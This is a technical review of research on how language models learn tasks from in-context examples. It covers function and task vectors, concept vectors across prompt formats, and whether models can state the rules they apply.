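Prompts with several tasks in a row show how local these states are. In one, the input "Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch" calls for a capital, an antonym and a company, so the answer is "Banjul, light, Nintendo". The state before the first answer made the model do only the first task. When the researchers copied that state to the comma before a later answer, accuracy on that answer was below 1% in the Gemma 3 models. When they instead copied the state from the matching comma in a prompt with examples, accuracy was 30% to 46%. The model seems to assemble much of what it needs for each task only when it reaches that task.

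### Is this a way of weighing evidence?

Adding up contributions from separate examples resembles Bayesian updating, which on a logarithmic scale adds the evidence from each example to the prior odds. But an attention head computes a weighted average, because its weights add up to one. If ten examples that each identify the rule contribute the same vector, their average is that same vector, whereas the total Bayesian evidence is ten times the evidence from one example. A weighted sum with fixed weights therefore doesn't accumulate evidence by itself. Extra examples can still help by averaging out noise or by drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt, and later layers can respond to the resulting vector in complicated ways.

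Reweighting corrects the main fault of an average. If ambiguous examples get almost no weight, the result depends almost entirely on the identifying ones, as it should under Bayes' rule. Wang and colleagues prove that training for accurate predictions can produce this weighting in a simplified transformer with one attention head that has to distinguish two tasks. In every optimal solution that does better than chance, the ambiguous examples get less attention whenever the prompt also contains identifying ones. The network doesn't need to calculate probabilities to do this.

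A simpler mechanism could produce much of the same behaviour. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the rival rule was copying, so a head that gave more weight to pairs whose output differs from the input would pick out the identifying examples without comparing any rules. The fifth task, translating English into Japanese, is a better test because no answer is a copy of its input. Its ambiguous answers are also correct in Chinese, as with "university → 大学". With five examples, the weight on the identifying pairs still rose from 46% to 69% of the total, though attention became less concentrated than in the past-tense task. This counts against a mechanism that only checks whether the output differs from the input, but identifying answers such as "玉ねぎ" ("onion") contain characters that Chinese doesn't use, and a head could respond to those.

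Another experiment by Wang and colleagues also makes it doubtful that the heads compare rules. They computed the last token's query vector from prompts whose examples followed a different mapping, such as copying the input or reversing the pairs, and used it with the original examples. In many cases, accuracy stayed within a few points of the original. If the query vector represented which rules were still possible, examples of the wrong rule should have lowered accuracy more. The researchers call this work exploratory and suggest that examples only need to bring the query vector into roughly the right region.

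A stronger test would use examples that favour a rule to different degrees. In most of the ambiguous prompts in these experiments, each pair either settles which rule applies or leaves it open, and a crude filter can handle such pairs. Under Bayes' rule, a pair that is 64 times as probable under the right rule as under its rival should count exactly twice as much as one that is 8 times as probable. Researchers could create such pairs in the modular arithmetic task by varying how often each example's answer is wrong, then check whether a trained transformer weights the examples in the same proportions.

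## How far one vector amounts to a concept

Injecting one vector can make a model answer "Damascus" for Syria and "Tokyo" for Japan, so the vector is a candidate for the model's concept of a capital city. For these tasks, a concept is something that determines how the answer depends on the query. A vector that is a concept should be much the same whether the task is given as examples, as an instruction, as a multiple-choice question or in French, because Tokyo's relation to Japan is the same in all of them. It should also cover the whole rule, including any part that applies only to some inputs. And the model should rely on the vector when it works from examples, because a vector that triggers the task when injected might only activate the concept.

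### One relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, past tenses and plurals, but not capitals. Each relation appeared in three formats: English word pairs, French word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions with four options. They gave 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, to four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights.

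In the largest Llama model, a relation's function vector from word pairs was nearly orthogonal to its vector from multiple-choice questions (cosine similarity close to 0). Vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even across seven different relations. The need to answer with a letter might explain the split, so the researchers also tried multiple-choice prompts in which the model writes out the chosen word, but the vectors still grouped by format. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format".

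Vectors with these similarities could still share a concept. Suppose each vector consists of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, with all parts at right angles. Two antonym vectors from different formats then have a similarity of only 1/10, although both contain the same antonym part. An antonym vector and a synonym vector from the same format have a similarity of 9/10, which matches the average the researchers found. Near-orthogonality across formats therefore shows that format dominates the vectors, but a small shared part could still strongly affect the answer.

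### Choosing heads by what they represent

To find a representation that depends less on format, Opiełka and colleagues turned to representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each attention head, they recorded its output at the last token of every prompt and calculated the cosine similarity between every two prompts. They then drew up a second table, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that shared a relation and a 0 for each pair that didn't, whatever the format. A head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

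concept score = ρ(similarity of the head's outputs, same relation or not)

A head scores highly if its outputs for "hot → cold" and "chaud → froid" are more alike than its outputs for English antonyms and English synonyms. The score doesn't measure whether the head affects the answer. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. A function vector instead sums the outputs of the heads that most raise the probability of the right answer.

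The two rankings picked out mostly different heads, though in similar layers. The table shows how many heads they had in common.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats, but this is partly guaranteed because the researchers ranked the heads by the same similarity that the comparison measures. The vectors also still reflected format, as those from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.55. Injection is a fairer test because the researchers did not choose the heads for their effect on answers.

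### What each kind of vector does

Each prompt in the injection test contained three antonym pairs, then two English words with their French translations, then a query. Without an added vector, the models tended to continue translating. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% of its probability to the start of a French word and 2% to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

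| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the French function vector produced the right relation, but in the wrong language. The multiple-choice vector produced the bracket that opens each answer in that format.

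This example is a single query, and the researchers had tuned the injection strength on antonyms. Across all relations and models, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had a smaller effect that varied less between formats. Concept vectors also scored as more consistent when the researchers compared the full next-token probabilities after injection, but that measure favours weak vectors, because a vector with no effect would score as perfectly consistent.

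A test in Spanish is better evidence of an abstract antonym representation. The prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English, and the query was a Spanish word such as "vivo" ("alive"). Concept vectors extracted from English antonyms pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, "muerto", rather than an English word. The vector evidently supplied the antonym relation, while the language came from the prompt. Function vectors carried some information about language, though it wasn't specific to one language. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French translations almost as strongly as those from French prompts.

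But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and copying the outputs of their heads into prompts with mismatched pairs did not restore the task. They seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to start one. Concept vectors are the more stable of the two kinds, but there is little evidence that the model uses them. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation and the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept heads might be a backup that makes little difference while the function-vector heads work.

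Another of their experiments suggests that function-vector heads are less tied to format than the similarities imply. They copied the average output of one head at a time from prompts in one format into prompts in another format whose example pairs were mismatched. Copying the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts into English word-pair prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average, and copying from French pairs into English ones raised it by 0.41. Transfer into multiple-choice prompts barely worked, with gains of 0.02 or less. Some of the improvement may come from removing what the head had picked up from the mismatched pairs. But multiple-choice outputs probably couldn't help this much with open-ended questions unless they contained something about the relation that both formats can use.

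### Examples and instructions

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" specifies the same task as a list of countries and their capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors extracted from such instructions with those extracted from examples. They used about 50 of Todd and colleagues' datasets and had a large Llama model write the instructions.

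An instruction has no outputs to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues made control prompts by replacing the instruction with random text to which the model assigned about the same probability, with passages from Wikipedia, or with instructions for other tasks. They averaged the results and kept the 20 heads with the largest effects. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from under 20% to over 50% in the best models.

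The vectors built from instructions and those built from examples shared 7 of 20 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion weights, and 4 of 20 in those with 8 billion. Chance alone would give less than one shared head, so the two mechanisms overlap, but not by much. The instruction heads had smaller effects, which suggests that the model spreads information from instructions over more heads.

Adding both vectors at once generally worked better than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors contain different information, but their control weakens the argument, because adding the same vector twice helped about as much for some models. At least part of the gain therefore comes from a stronger intervention.

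They also took the heads found with one kind of prompt and used the outputs those heads produced with the other kind. Accuracy fell in both cases, but usually less when instruction heads were combined with outputs from examples than in the reverse case. The heads that matter for instructions thus seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

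Instruction vectors worked much better in models with further training on instructions and human preferences. In three of the base models, though, a vector taken from the further-trained version raised accuracy almost as much as it did in that version. So these base models could largely carry out the task once they had the vector, but they lacked the ability to form it from an instruction.

Luo, Darrell and Bar reach the opposite conclusion for models that process both text and images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, they report that the same vector represents a task whether it is presented in text or images, and through examples or instructions. As evidence, they show that a vector from one medium can trigger the task in the other.

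The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Two sets of heads can write the same information into the residual stream, so different heads don't prove different representations. Transfer doesn't prove that two vectors are the same either, because each only needs to contain enough information to make the model do the task. Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. They didn't test the whole states that Hendel and colleagues used, which might contain one.

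A change of wording seems to matter less than a change of format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models with 7 to 9 billion weights on twelve tasks, each with eight templates, such as "The opposite of big is" and "antonym(big) =" for antonyms. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from one template worked nearly as well in the others. When the template changed, accuracy stayed at 74% on antonyms but fell from 67% to 63% on capitals and from 89% to 79% on past tenses.

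The test behind these scores is easier than it looks, because every template includes the task. A vector injected into "The capital of Peru is" may help the model follow an instruction already in the prompt, so the scores are weak evidence that the vector could specify "capital of" by itself.

Nadaf also found that the cosine similarity between two vectors hardly predicted whether one would work in the other's template. After accounting for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. This is another reason to judge whether function vectors represent the same concept more by their effects in a new format than by whether they are nearly orthogonal.

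### Rules that run both ways

A vector can be stable and still represent only part of a rule. Dong and colleagues' argument that a task vector, like a single example, can't cover most two-way rules starts from the simple gradient-descent account, in which a model builds a matrix W from its examples and multiplies the query by it. With just one example, whose input is u and whose output is v, the prediction for a query x is

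Wx = v (u · x)

The term in brackets is a number, so every prediction is a multiple of v, which makes the matrix rank-one. If W takes x to y and y back to x, both words must be multiples of v, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c², which must therefore equal 1. So either y = x, which is copying, or y = −x, which is a sign reversal.

To test this, Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain both "go → went" and "ate → eat", so the model has to give the past of a present-tense verb and the present of a past-tense one. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-7B with ten examples, then with a task vector.

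| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Present and past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
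| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

The vector fails most clearly on letters. With examples the model made no mistakes, but with the vector it found the right letter and did not reliably use the right case. The result for past tenses is less clear, because the model got only 52% right even with examples, and the vector can't be expected to encode a rule that the model hadn't inferred. Still, the vector kept only about 63% of the few-shot accuracy on mixed past tenses, compared with 88% on antonyms.

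Sign reversal would account for the antonym result, but the rank-one argument would also rule out capital cities. If every prediction were a multiple of one vector, the matrix couldn't map both Japan to Tokyo and Peru to Lima, because the vectors for the two cities would have to lie along the same line. Task vectors handle capitals well, so the rest of the network must be using stored facts to produce much of the answer. If it can do that for capitals, the theorem alone can't explain why it fails on mixed past tenses.

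A simpler explanation is that "opposite of" is the same relation whichever word comes first, so a model can apply it without checking anything about the query. Switching verbs between present and past involves two relations, and the model has to check the verb's tense to choose between them. A vector made from a mixture of examples could easily contain both relations but not the rule for choosing between them, and the model would then often choose the wrong direction.

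The two explanations predict different results for married couples. "Spouse of" is also symmetric and has one name, but there is no reason for Marie Curie's vector to be the negative of Pierre's. If a task vector worked for couples the model knows, sign reversal would look unnecessary. If it failed on those couples but worked on antonyms, Dong and colleagues' explanation would gain considerable support.

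Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum over the examples. This fits the part of the theory about how task vectors form, but it doesn't show that the vector then acts as one example. In the version published in 2026, Dong and colleagues dropped the name "linear combination" conjecture for their proposal and described task vectors as "representative demonstrations".

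### Several vectors, or one with several parts

If one vector acts as one example, several should make up for its limits. Dong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-13B by replacing the state at each arrow in a few-shot prompt with a vector from a different set of examples. On the two-way tasks, accuracy with four examples was 67% without any vectors, 70% with a single vector at the last arrow, and 73% with five vectors. With fewer examples, the extra vectors added one to two points.

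This improvement is smaller than one would expect if the limits of a single vector were holding the model back. But the prompt still contained the examples, which may already have supplied much of what a single vector lacks. A harder test would be to inject several vectors while using a prompt with no real examples.

A task that involves several operations may still need only one vector. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) report in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* that, for visual reasoning tasks made up of clearly defined subtasks, the vector for a complex task is approximately the sum of the vectors for its parts. Similarly, Todd and colleagues succeeded in calculating a vector for "capital of the last country in the list". Both parts of that task apply to every query, so adding their vectors is enough. A task that switches between "present to past" and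 "past to present" also needs a rule for when to use each, which adding the two vectors would not supply.

Language tasks outside the usual word lists suggest further limits. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences containing "not", "no" or "n't". One task was to extract the negating word, and another was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

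Function vectors for finding the negating word recovered about 90% of the answers that GPT-J gave correctly with ten examples, and about 80% for Qwen3-4B. For finding the negation's scope, vectors recovered between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the form of the answer. Accuracy with examples also depended heavily on the form of the answer. Qwen3-4B got 76% right when it had to copy out the scope but only 33% when it had to give the scope's last word.

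This gap counts against the idea that the model uses one concept of scope in both tasks, because anyone who has found the scope can read off its last word. The model might instead have failed to infer from the examples that it should give the last word. Yanaka and Yamamoto also point out that an answer of several words may be hard to represent in one vector. Their scope results involve both a harder concept and a harder kind of output, so they don't show which of the two is responsible.

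### Steering without decoding

Nadaf tested whether injecting a vector fails when the model's internal states lack the necessary information. For each task and model, he compared accuracy after injection with how well the logit lens could decode the answers without the vector. The logit lens converts the state at each layer into token probabilities, much as Merullo and colleagues did with GPT-2. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if its first token was among the ten most probable.

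He expected to find tasks where the answer was readable but injection failed, but only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model were like this. In 10 others, injection worked although the lens found the answer less than 10% of the time. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy reached 88% after injection at layer 4, while the lens did no better than 5.6% at any layer.

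These figures should be treated with caution. The 5.6% comes from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, and a model of this size should do far better on prompts such as "The capital of France is". After injection, the best lens score was only 7.8%. If that score also covers the last layer, the right city was hardly ever among the most likely next tokens, even though the model's written answers were mostly correct.

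The likely reason for the gap on capitals is that the two scores count different things, so the gap may reflect the scoring more than anything inside the model. Injection succeeds if the right answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, but decoding with the lens succeeds only if it finds the answer's first token immediately. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would therefore count as steerable but not decodable. So would one that wrote "Paris" with a space in front, if the scoring expected the token without a space.

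Nadaf also trained small neural networks to recover answers from the models' states. The networks succeeded in five of the ten cases, including capitals in the base Llama model, where the right token was among the network's top ten 40% of the time. The capitals result is weak evidence that the state contained the full answer, because the networks were tested on countries that weren't in their training data. Hardly any two countries share a capital, so the networks could mostly succeed only when the first token was a fragment common to several capitals. In the other five cases, three of which involved the colours of objects, the networks could not reliably recover the answers.

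Even on tasks where injecting the function vector gave over 90% accuracy, such as forming past tenses and plurals, the 50 tokens closest to the vector were mostly unrelated to the task. On average across models, at most 3.5% of those tokens were correct outputs. Nadaf infers that function vectors encode instructions to the rest of the network, not answers.

A function vector could be a concept even if it doesn't contain the individual answers. A rule for capitals doesn't have to contain "Tokyo", any more than a rule for adding has to contain every sum. In practice, though, researchers can't tell by decoding a vector whether it represents "capital of" or "largest city of".

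Vectors may also work differently in different models. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, injecting the vector for object colours raised the lens score from about 1% to 92%, so the answer became readable inside the network. In Llama and Gemma, successful injections often left the lens score almost unchanged. Unless these differences also come from the scoring, a vector that adds something close to the answer in one model may act more like an instruction in another.

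### If the concept is spread over many parts

The models may still have concepts. A concept could be distributed over many heads, layers and positions, in which case a method that extracts one vector would capture only part of it. Different formats might bring out different parts, which would explain why vectors extracted from examples rely on different heads than vectors extracted from instructions.

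Some evidence suggests that a single task vector can combine several separate features with material that the task doesn't need. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* describes splitting task vectors into a few components with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite internal states as combinations of a few features. The cleaned-up combination was easier to interpret and worked better than the original vector.

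The extraction methods are also imperfect, so some of the failures on two-way rules or negation scope might disappear with a better vector. Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors directly to produce the right answers instead of taking them from a model's states. The trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at any layer or position. But training can also find a vector that the model would never produce from examples, so success would show that one vector is enough to trigger the task, but not whether the model normally represents the task that way.

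The reply that a concept may be spread over several vectors can accommodate almost any result, because if one set of vectors fails, a larger set can be proposed. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to fix the set in advance. They could use English word pairs to find the directions that the model needs for antonyms, then remove those directions while it answers multiple-choice questions and French prompts. If the model lost antonyms in every format but could still give synonyms and past tenses, the formats would share a concept, however many directions it took. If removing the directions harmed only English word pairs, the model would more likely have a separate procedure for each format.

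Removing the concept heads could also show what they do. If they are a backup, removing them should do little harm until the function-vector heads are removed too. If they detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, removing them should immediately weaken those heads' output. Researchers would need to test heads individually as well as in whole groups, because heads with opposite effects can mask each other, as Wang found.

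## Stating the rule and applying it

Researchers can also ask a model which rule its examples follow. A model applies the antonym rule if it answers "small" for "big" and gives the opposites of other words too. To state the rule, it has to write something like "give the opposite", which a reader could use without seeing the examples.

### Instructions written from five examples

In 2022, Honovich and colleagues tested this question with a prompt in which a friend had received an instruction and five inputs, and had written an output for each input. The prompt listed the five pairs and ended with "The instruction was" for the model to complete. They used 100 sets of five pairs for each of their 24 tasks.

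The same instruction can be worded in many ways, so comparing it with a reference answer is unreliable. GPT-3 even earned some credit for "Write an output for every input", which resembles a real instruction but doesn't describe the task. The researchers therefore added a second measure, execution accuracy. They gave a model each instruction with a new input and no examples, and checked whether it produced the right output.

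The model that carried out the instructions was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. InstructGPT's own instructions averaged 43.6, compared with 66.4 for instructions people wrote from the same kind of prompt. The original GPT-3's instructions averaged only 6.5, although both models had 175 billion weights and got over 80% of antonyms right from five examples. GPT-3's most common "instruction" for antonyms was "The friend's output was:", so it may have failed mainly because it didn't do what the prompt asked.

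### "Reverse the input"

When InstructGPT tried to describe the antonym task, it wrote "Reverse the input" in 60% of cases and "Reverse the word" in another 11%. When it followed these instructions, it reversed the letters, so its score on antonyms could hardly have been above 29% even if all its other descriptions were perfect. It got 83% of antonyms right when it answered from examples. In a separate check, all five people described the task correctly.

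InstructGPT probably did not infer that the task was to reverse letters. One of the benchmark's pairs is "won → lost", and "won" with its letters reversed is "now". Alongside pairs like that, "reverse" can only refer to the meaning. On its own, "Reverse the input" sounds like an instruction about letters, and the model that carried it out had no examples to show otherwise. Execution accuracy therefore depends on whether a description is clear without the examples, as well as on whether the model that wrote it inferred the right rule.

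In the plurals task, about a quarter of InstructGPT's descriptions were "Add 's' to the end of each word", which is wrong for many nouns. The model given this instruction often produced the correct plural anyway, such as "lives" for "life". It evidently identified the task from the inexact description and applied what it had already learned about plurals.

An instruction can work without describing the task. When the task was to put sentences into the passive, InstructGPT described it as swapping the subject and the object 98% of the time. Taken literally, that turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3 scored higher on this task, partly because one of its empty phrases, "The friend wrote the following output:", often happened to make InstructGPT rephrase the input in the passive.

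### Choosing among several descriptions

Honovich and colleagues had the model generate one instruction, picking the most likely token at each step. Later in 2022, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues had the model write many candidate instructions, usually 50, and kept the one with the highest execution accuracy on pairs with known answers. With this method, the same InstructGPT model produced "to write the opposite of the word given", which scored 83% on new words, the same as InstructGPT's accuracy with five examples.

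GPT-3 improved too. When it both proposed and carried out the instructions, the best one for antonyms began "to translate the input word into its own antonym" and scored 79%. Picking the best of fifty attempts certainly helps, but GPT-3 would be unlikely to mention antonyms if the examples hadn't led it to. Its near-total failure on the original test is therefore weak evidence that it hadn't inferred the task.

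Choosing the instruction with the highest score can also select a false description of the rule. For the rhyming task, an instruction to capitalise the first letter of the input scored highest, at 100%, while a correct instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55%. The scoring ignored capitalisation and accepted any word from the input's rhyming group, which apparently included the input itself. When Zhou and colleagues added examples to the prompt, the capitalising instruction's accuracy fell to 3%, while the correct instruction's reached 61%.

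*ItD* (2024) went further and trained models on data they had generated themselves. The method relies on the fact that models tend to be better at carrying out a rule than at finding one. A model first guesses rules from real examples, then invents input–output pairs that fit each guess, and finally trains on recovering the rule from the pairs. When it states a rule for a new task, the method considers each pair separately and combines the results:

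P(rule | all n pairs) ∝ P(rule)^(−(n−1)) × P(rule | pair 1) × … × P(rule | pair n)

Each factor on the right includes the rule's prior probability, so multiplying n of them counts the prior n times. The first term removes the extra n − 1 copies. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent once the rule is fixed, as in the Bayesian accounts of in-context learning.

The table gives execution accuracy for rules that Llama 2 7B wrote and ChatGPT carried out. "Hypothesis search" means the model wrote several rules, tried them on the examples and kept the best.

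| Source of the rule | Antonyms | Average of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40.8 | 13.2 |
| Hypothesis search | 81.6 | 27.8 |
| Search, then revision | 81.0 | 28.7 |
| ItD | 80.4 | 38.7 |
| People | 81.1 | 67.8 |

On antonyms, hypothesis search alone matched the human-written instructions, so the remaining errors probably come mostly from ChatGPT's answers or the answer key. Training mattered more on other tasks, and it could lower the antonym score, which fell from 77.5 to 73.8 when ChatGPT trained on its own data with a simpler version of the method.

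### Newer models and less familiar rules

"Give the opposite" is a common instruction for a common task, so recent studies mostly use rules that a model can't already know by name. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives models examples of the altered version. Most models did better when given the rule in words without examples than when given 512 examples without the rule. Qwen2.5 14B fell back on ordinary arithmetic 14.5% of the time with 64 examples that followed a consistent rule, compared with 44.5% when the examples were incoherent, so the models weren't simply treating the strange examples as errors.

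*MatheMagic* also checks whether a model's stated rule reproduces the examples and whether it matches the true rule. For antonyms, "reverse the letters" would fail both checks. If the task is to name capitals and the examples are France, Kenya and Peru, "name the largest city" would reproduce the examples, because each capital is also the country's largest city, but it would not match the true rule.

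In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models received 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify the rule uniquely. Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted the labels of new inputs with 67% to 83% accuracy. When the researchers applied the rules the models stated, accuracy was only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated rules gave the wrong label for about a third of the inputs that the models had labelled correctly.

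The stated rules consistently included too many attributes. Each input had seven or eight attributes, of which at most three or four mattered, but on average the models listed about seven as relevant. This error is especially harmful for rules of the form "yes if any of these conditions holds", because almost every input meets at least one condition on a long list. A model following such a rule would answer "yes" nearly every time and get about half of a balanced test right. Telling the models which attributes and levels mattered fixed most of the errors, but adding one unnecessary level for each attribute usually brought many of them back. Asking the models to reason step by step or revise their answers did not reliably help.

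Reasoning models, which OpenAI and others have trained to work through a problem at length before answering, can propose and test possible rules on their own. Such a model could try "reverse the letters" on "won", get "now" and reject the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms one coloured grid into another. The models had to give both the rule and the new grid.

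With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But for about 27% of its correct answers, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without using the intended idea. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the rarest colour codes, sorting them by number and taking the second smallest. That rule fitted every example and produced the right answer.

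Testing hypotheses against the examples can't eliminate a rule like that, because the examples don't contradict it. A solver also needs a preference for natural rules over contrived ones. Only about 7% of people's correct answers came with unintended or wrong rules, but the comparison is uneven. People worked from coloured images, which gave them no reason to sort colours by number, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

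### If a model can't state the rule, did it infer it?

A model that answers correctly but can't state the rule may still have inferred it. The argument against this is that language models have plenty of practice at describing things, and "give the opposite" is only three words, so a model that had inferred the rule should be able to state it. On this view, its correct answers must come from something else.

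People often follow rules they can't state. English speakers pronounce the ending of "walked" as a "t", that of "begged" as a "d", and that of "wanted" as a separate syllable. They do the same with verbs they have never heard before, yet few could explain that the choice depends on the verb's last sound. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published a study of how people learn artificial grammars without being taught the rules. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) cites this study in its work on language models and artificial languages.

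Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, found a similar gap in GPT-3. The rules were simple, such as whether a text contains the word "lizard". On the three rules each model handled best, GPT-3 classified about 90% of unusual test inputs correctly but stated the rule only 7% of the time. GPT-4 stated it 72% of the time. They also trained a version of GPT-3 until it classified texts by ten such rules with over 90% accuracy, but it still couldn't state any of them. After further training on correct explanations, its explanations still scored zero on seven of the ten.

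A model can sometimes answer correctly without any general rule, so the comparison with people is inconclusive. *MIRAGE* (2024) reports that models needed fewer examples to solve new cases than to state the rule, and that they tended to reason from examples close to the new case. This could work for some past tenses, since "sing → sang" is a good guide to "ring", but it can't explain correct answers about capitals, which have to come from memory.

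*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also succeed without a rule by copying from the examples. In its text-based game, a hidden rule links a guardian's traits to the weapon or sequence of actions that defeats it. Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rule better also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.54. Among the seven human participants, the correlation was 0.85. Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well but stated almost nothing correct about the rule. On one task, success rose and fell with the chance of getting the right weapon by copying one from the examples, so copying explains those results better than a rule the models inferred but did not state.

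If a model can't state the rule for antonyms or capitals, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't inferred the rule, because copying and comparison with similar examples help little on those tasks. The same failure is stronger evidence in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where a model could probably get many labels right by comparing a new input with a hundred or more labelled ones.

A correct statement of the rule does not prove that the model used it. When researchers ask for a rule, the examples are usually still in the prompt, so the model may infer the rule afresh instead of reporting how it reached its earlier answers. Sherburn and colleagues accept that stating the rule is not enough to make an explanation faithful. They also point out that no set of test inputs can show exactly which rule a model follows. For example, a model that seems to check for the word "lizard" might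 be checking for either "lizard" or a made-up word that never appeared in the tests.

### The right rule with the wrong answer

A model can also state the rule correctly and then misapply it. Asking the model for the rule can therefore help show whether a wrong capital, such as "Toronto" for Canada, comes from a wrong fact or a wrong rule.

The grid puzzles produced many cases like this when the models received images instead of numbers. With access to programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so some of these failures came from vision rather than reasoning. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the models' abilities on text puzzles and understates them on image puzzles.

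In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, GPT-5.4-mini did better when it only had to name the right item or procedure than when it had to act on it over several steps. On the procedural tasks, the gap was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of it may come from the scoring, which gives less credit for succeeding on a later attempt.

A model that applies a rule correctly once may not do so consistently. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave recent open-weight models three examples of each grid rule and then ten new inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right on average, but every model solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the tasks. For Qwen3.5-27B, that share would be close to 63.5% if it either applied the whole rule without error or got every input wrong, and about 1% if each answer had an independent 63.5% chance of being right. The models probably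 inferred some rules that covered only part of the inputs, and applied others unreliably.

Liu and colleagues came closest to completely separating the ability to state a rule from the ability to apply it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only to state rules, and the share it stated correctly rose from 0% to 96%. Its accuracy in predicting answers for new inputs fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing, though this may only mean that the training stopped it from answering with a label. When they trained it on both tasks together, it stated 97% of the rules correctly and got 98% of the predictions right.

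## Where the ability comes from in pretraining

Few documents consist of unconnected pairs such as "France → Paris, Kenya → Nairobi", yet a model trained to predict ordinary text can continue such a list with the right capital. Xie and colleagues attribute this ability to the hidden concepts behind documents. It might also come from two simpler features of text, the tendency of related words to occur together and the tendency of phrases to recur.

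### Words that occur together

"France" appears in the same sentence as "Paris" much more often than it does with "Lima". In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) asked whether such co-occurrence is enough for a model to answer few-shot prompts. They first tested Llama 2 on 160 countries, including 31 whose capital is not the largest city. Each prompt had six examples, three of them from those 31 countries, so the examples ruled out "largest city" as the rule. Llama 2 still named the right capital for only 58% of the queries about those 31 countries, compared with 96% for the others. For US states, the corresponding figures were 69% and 84%.

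Larger cities appear more often in text, so a tendency to follow a country's name with the city most often mentioned alongside it would explain the gap. Missing facts may also contribute, since some of the 31 capitals, such as Dodoma in Tanzania, are not well known. The gap could explain why Gemma-2 models of three sizes all levelled off at about 0.9 on capitals. If Llama 2's two rates applied to a list with the same mix of countries, the score would be 0.89. The models and lists are different, though, so the match could be a coincidence.

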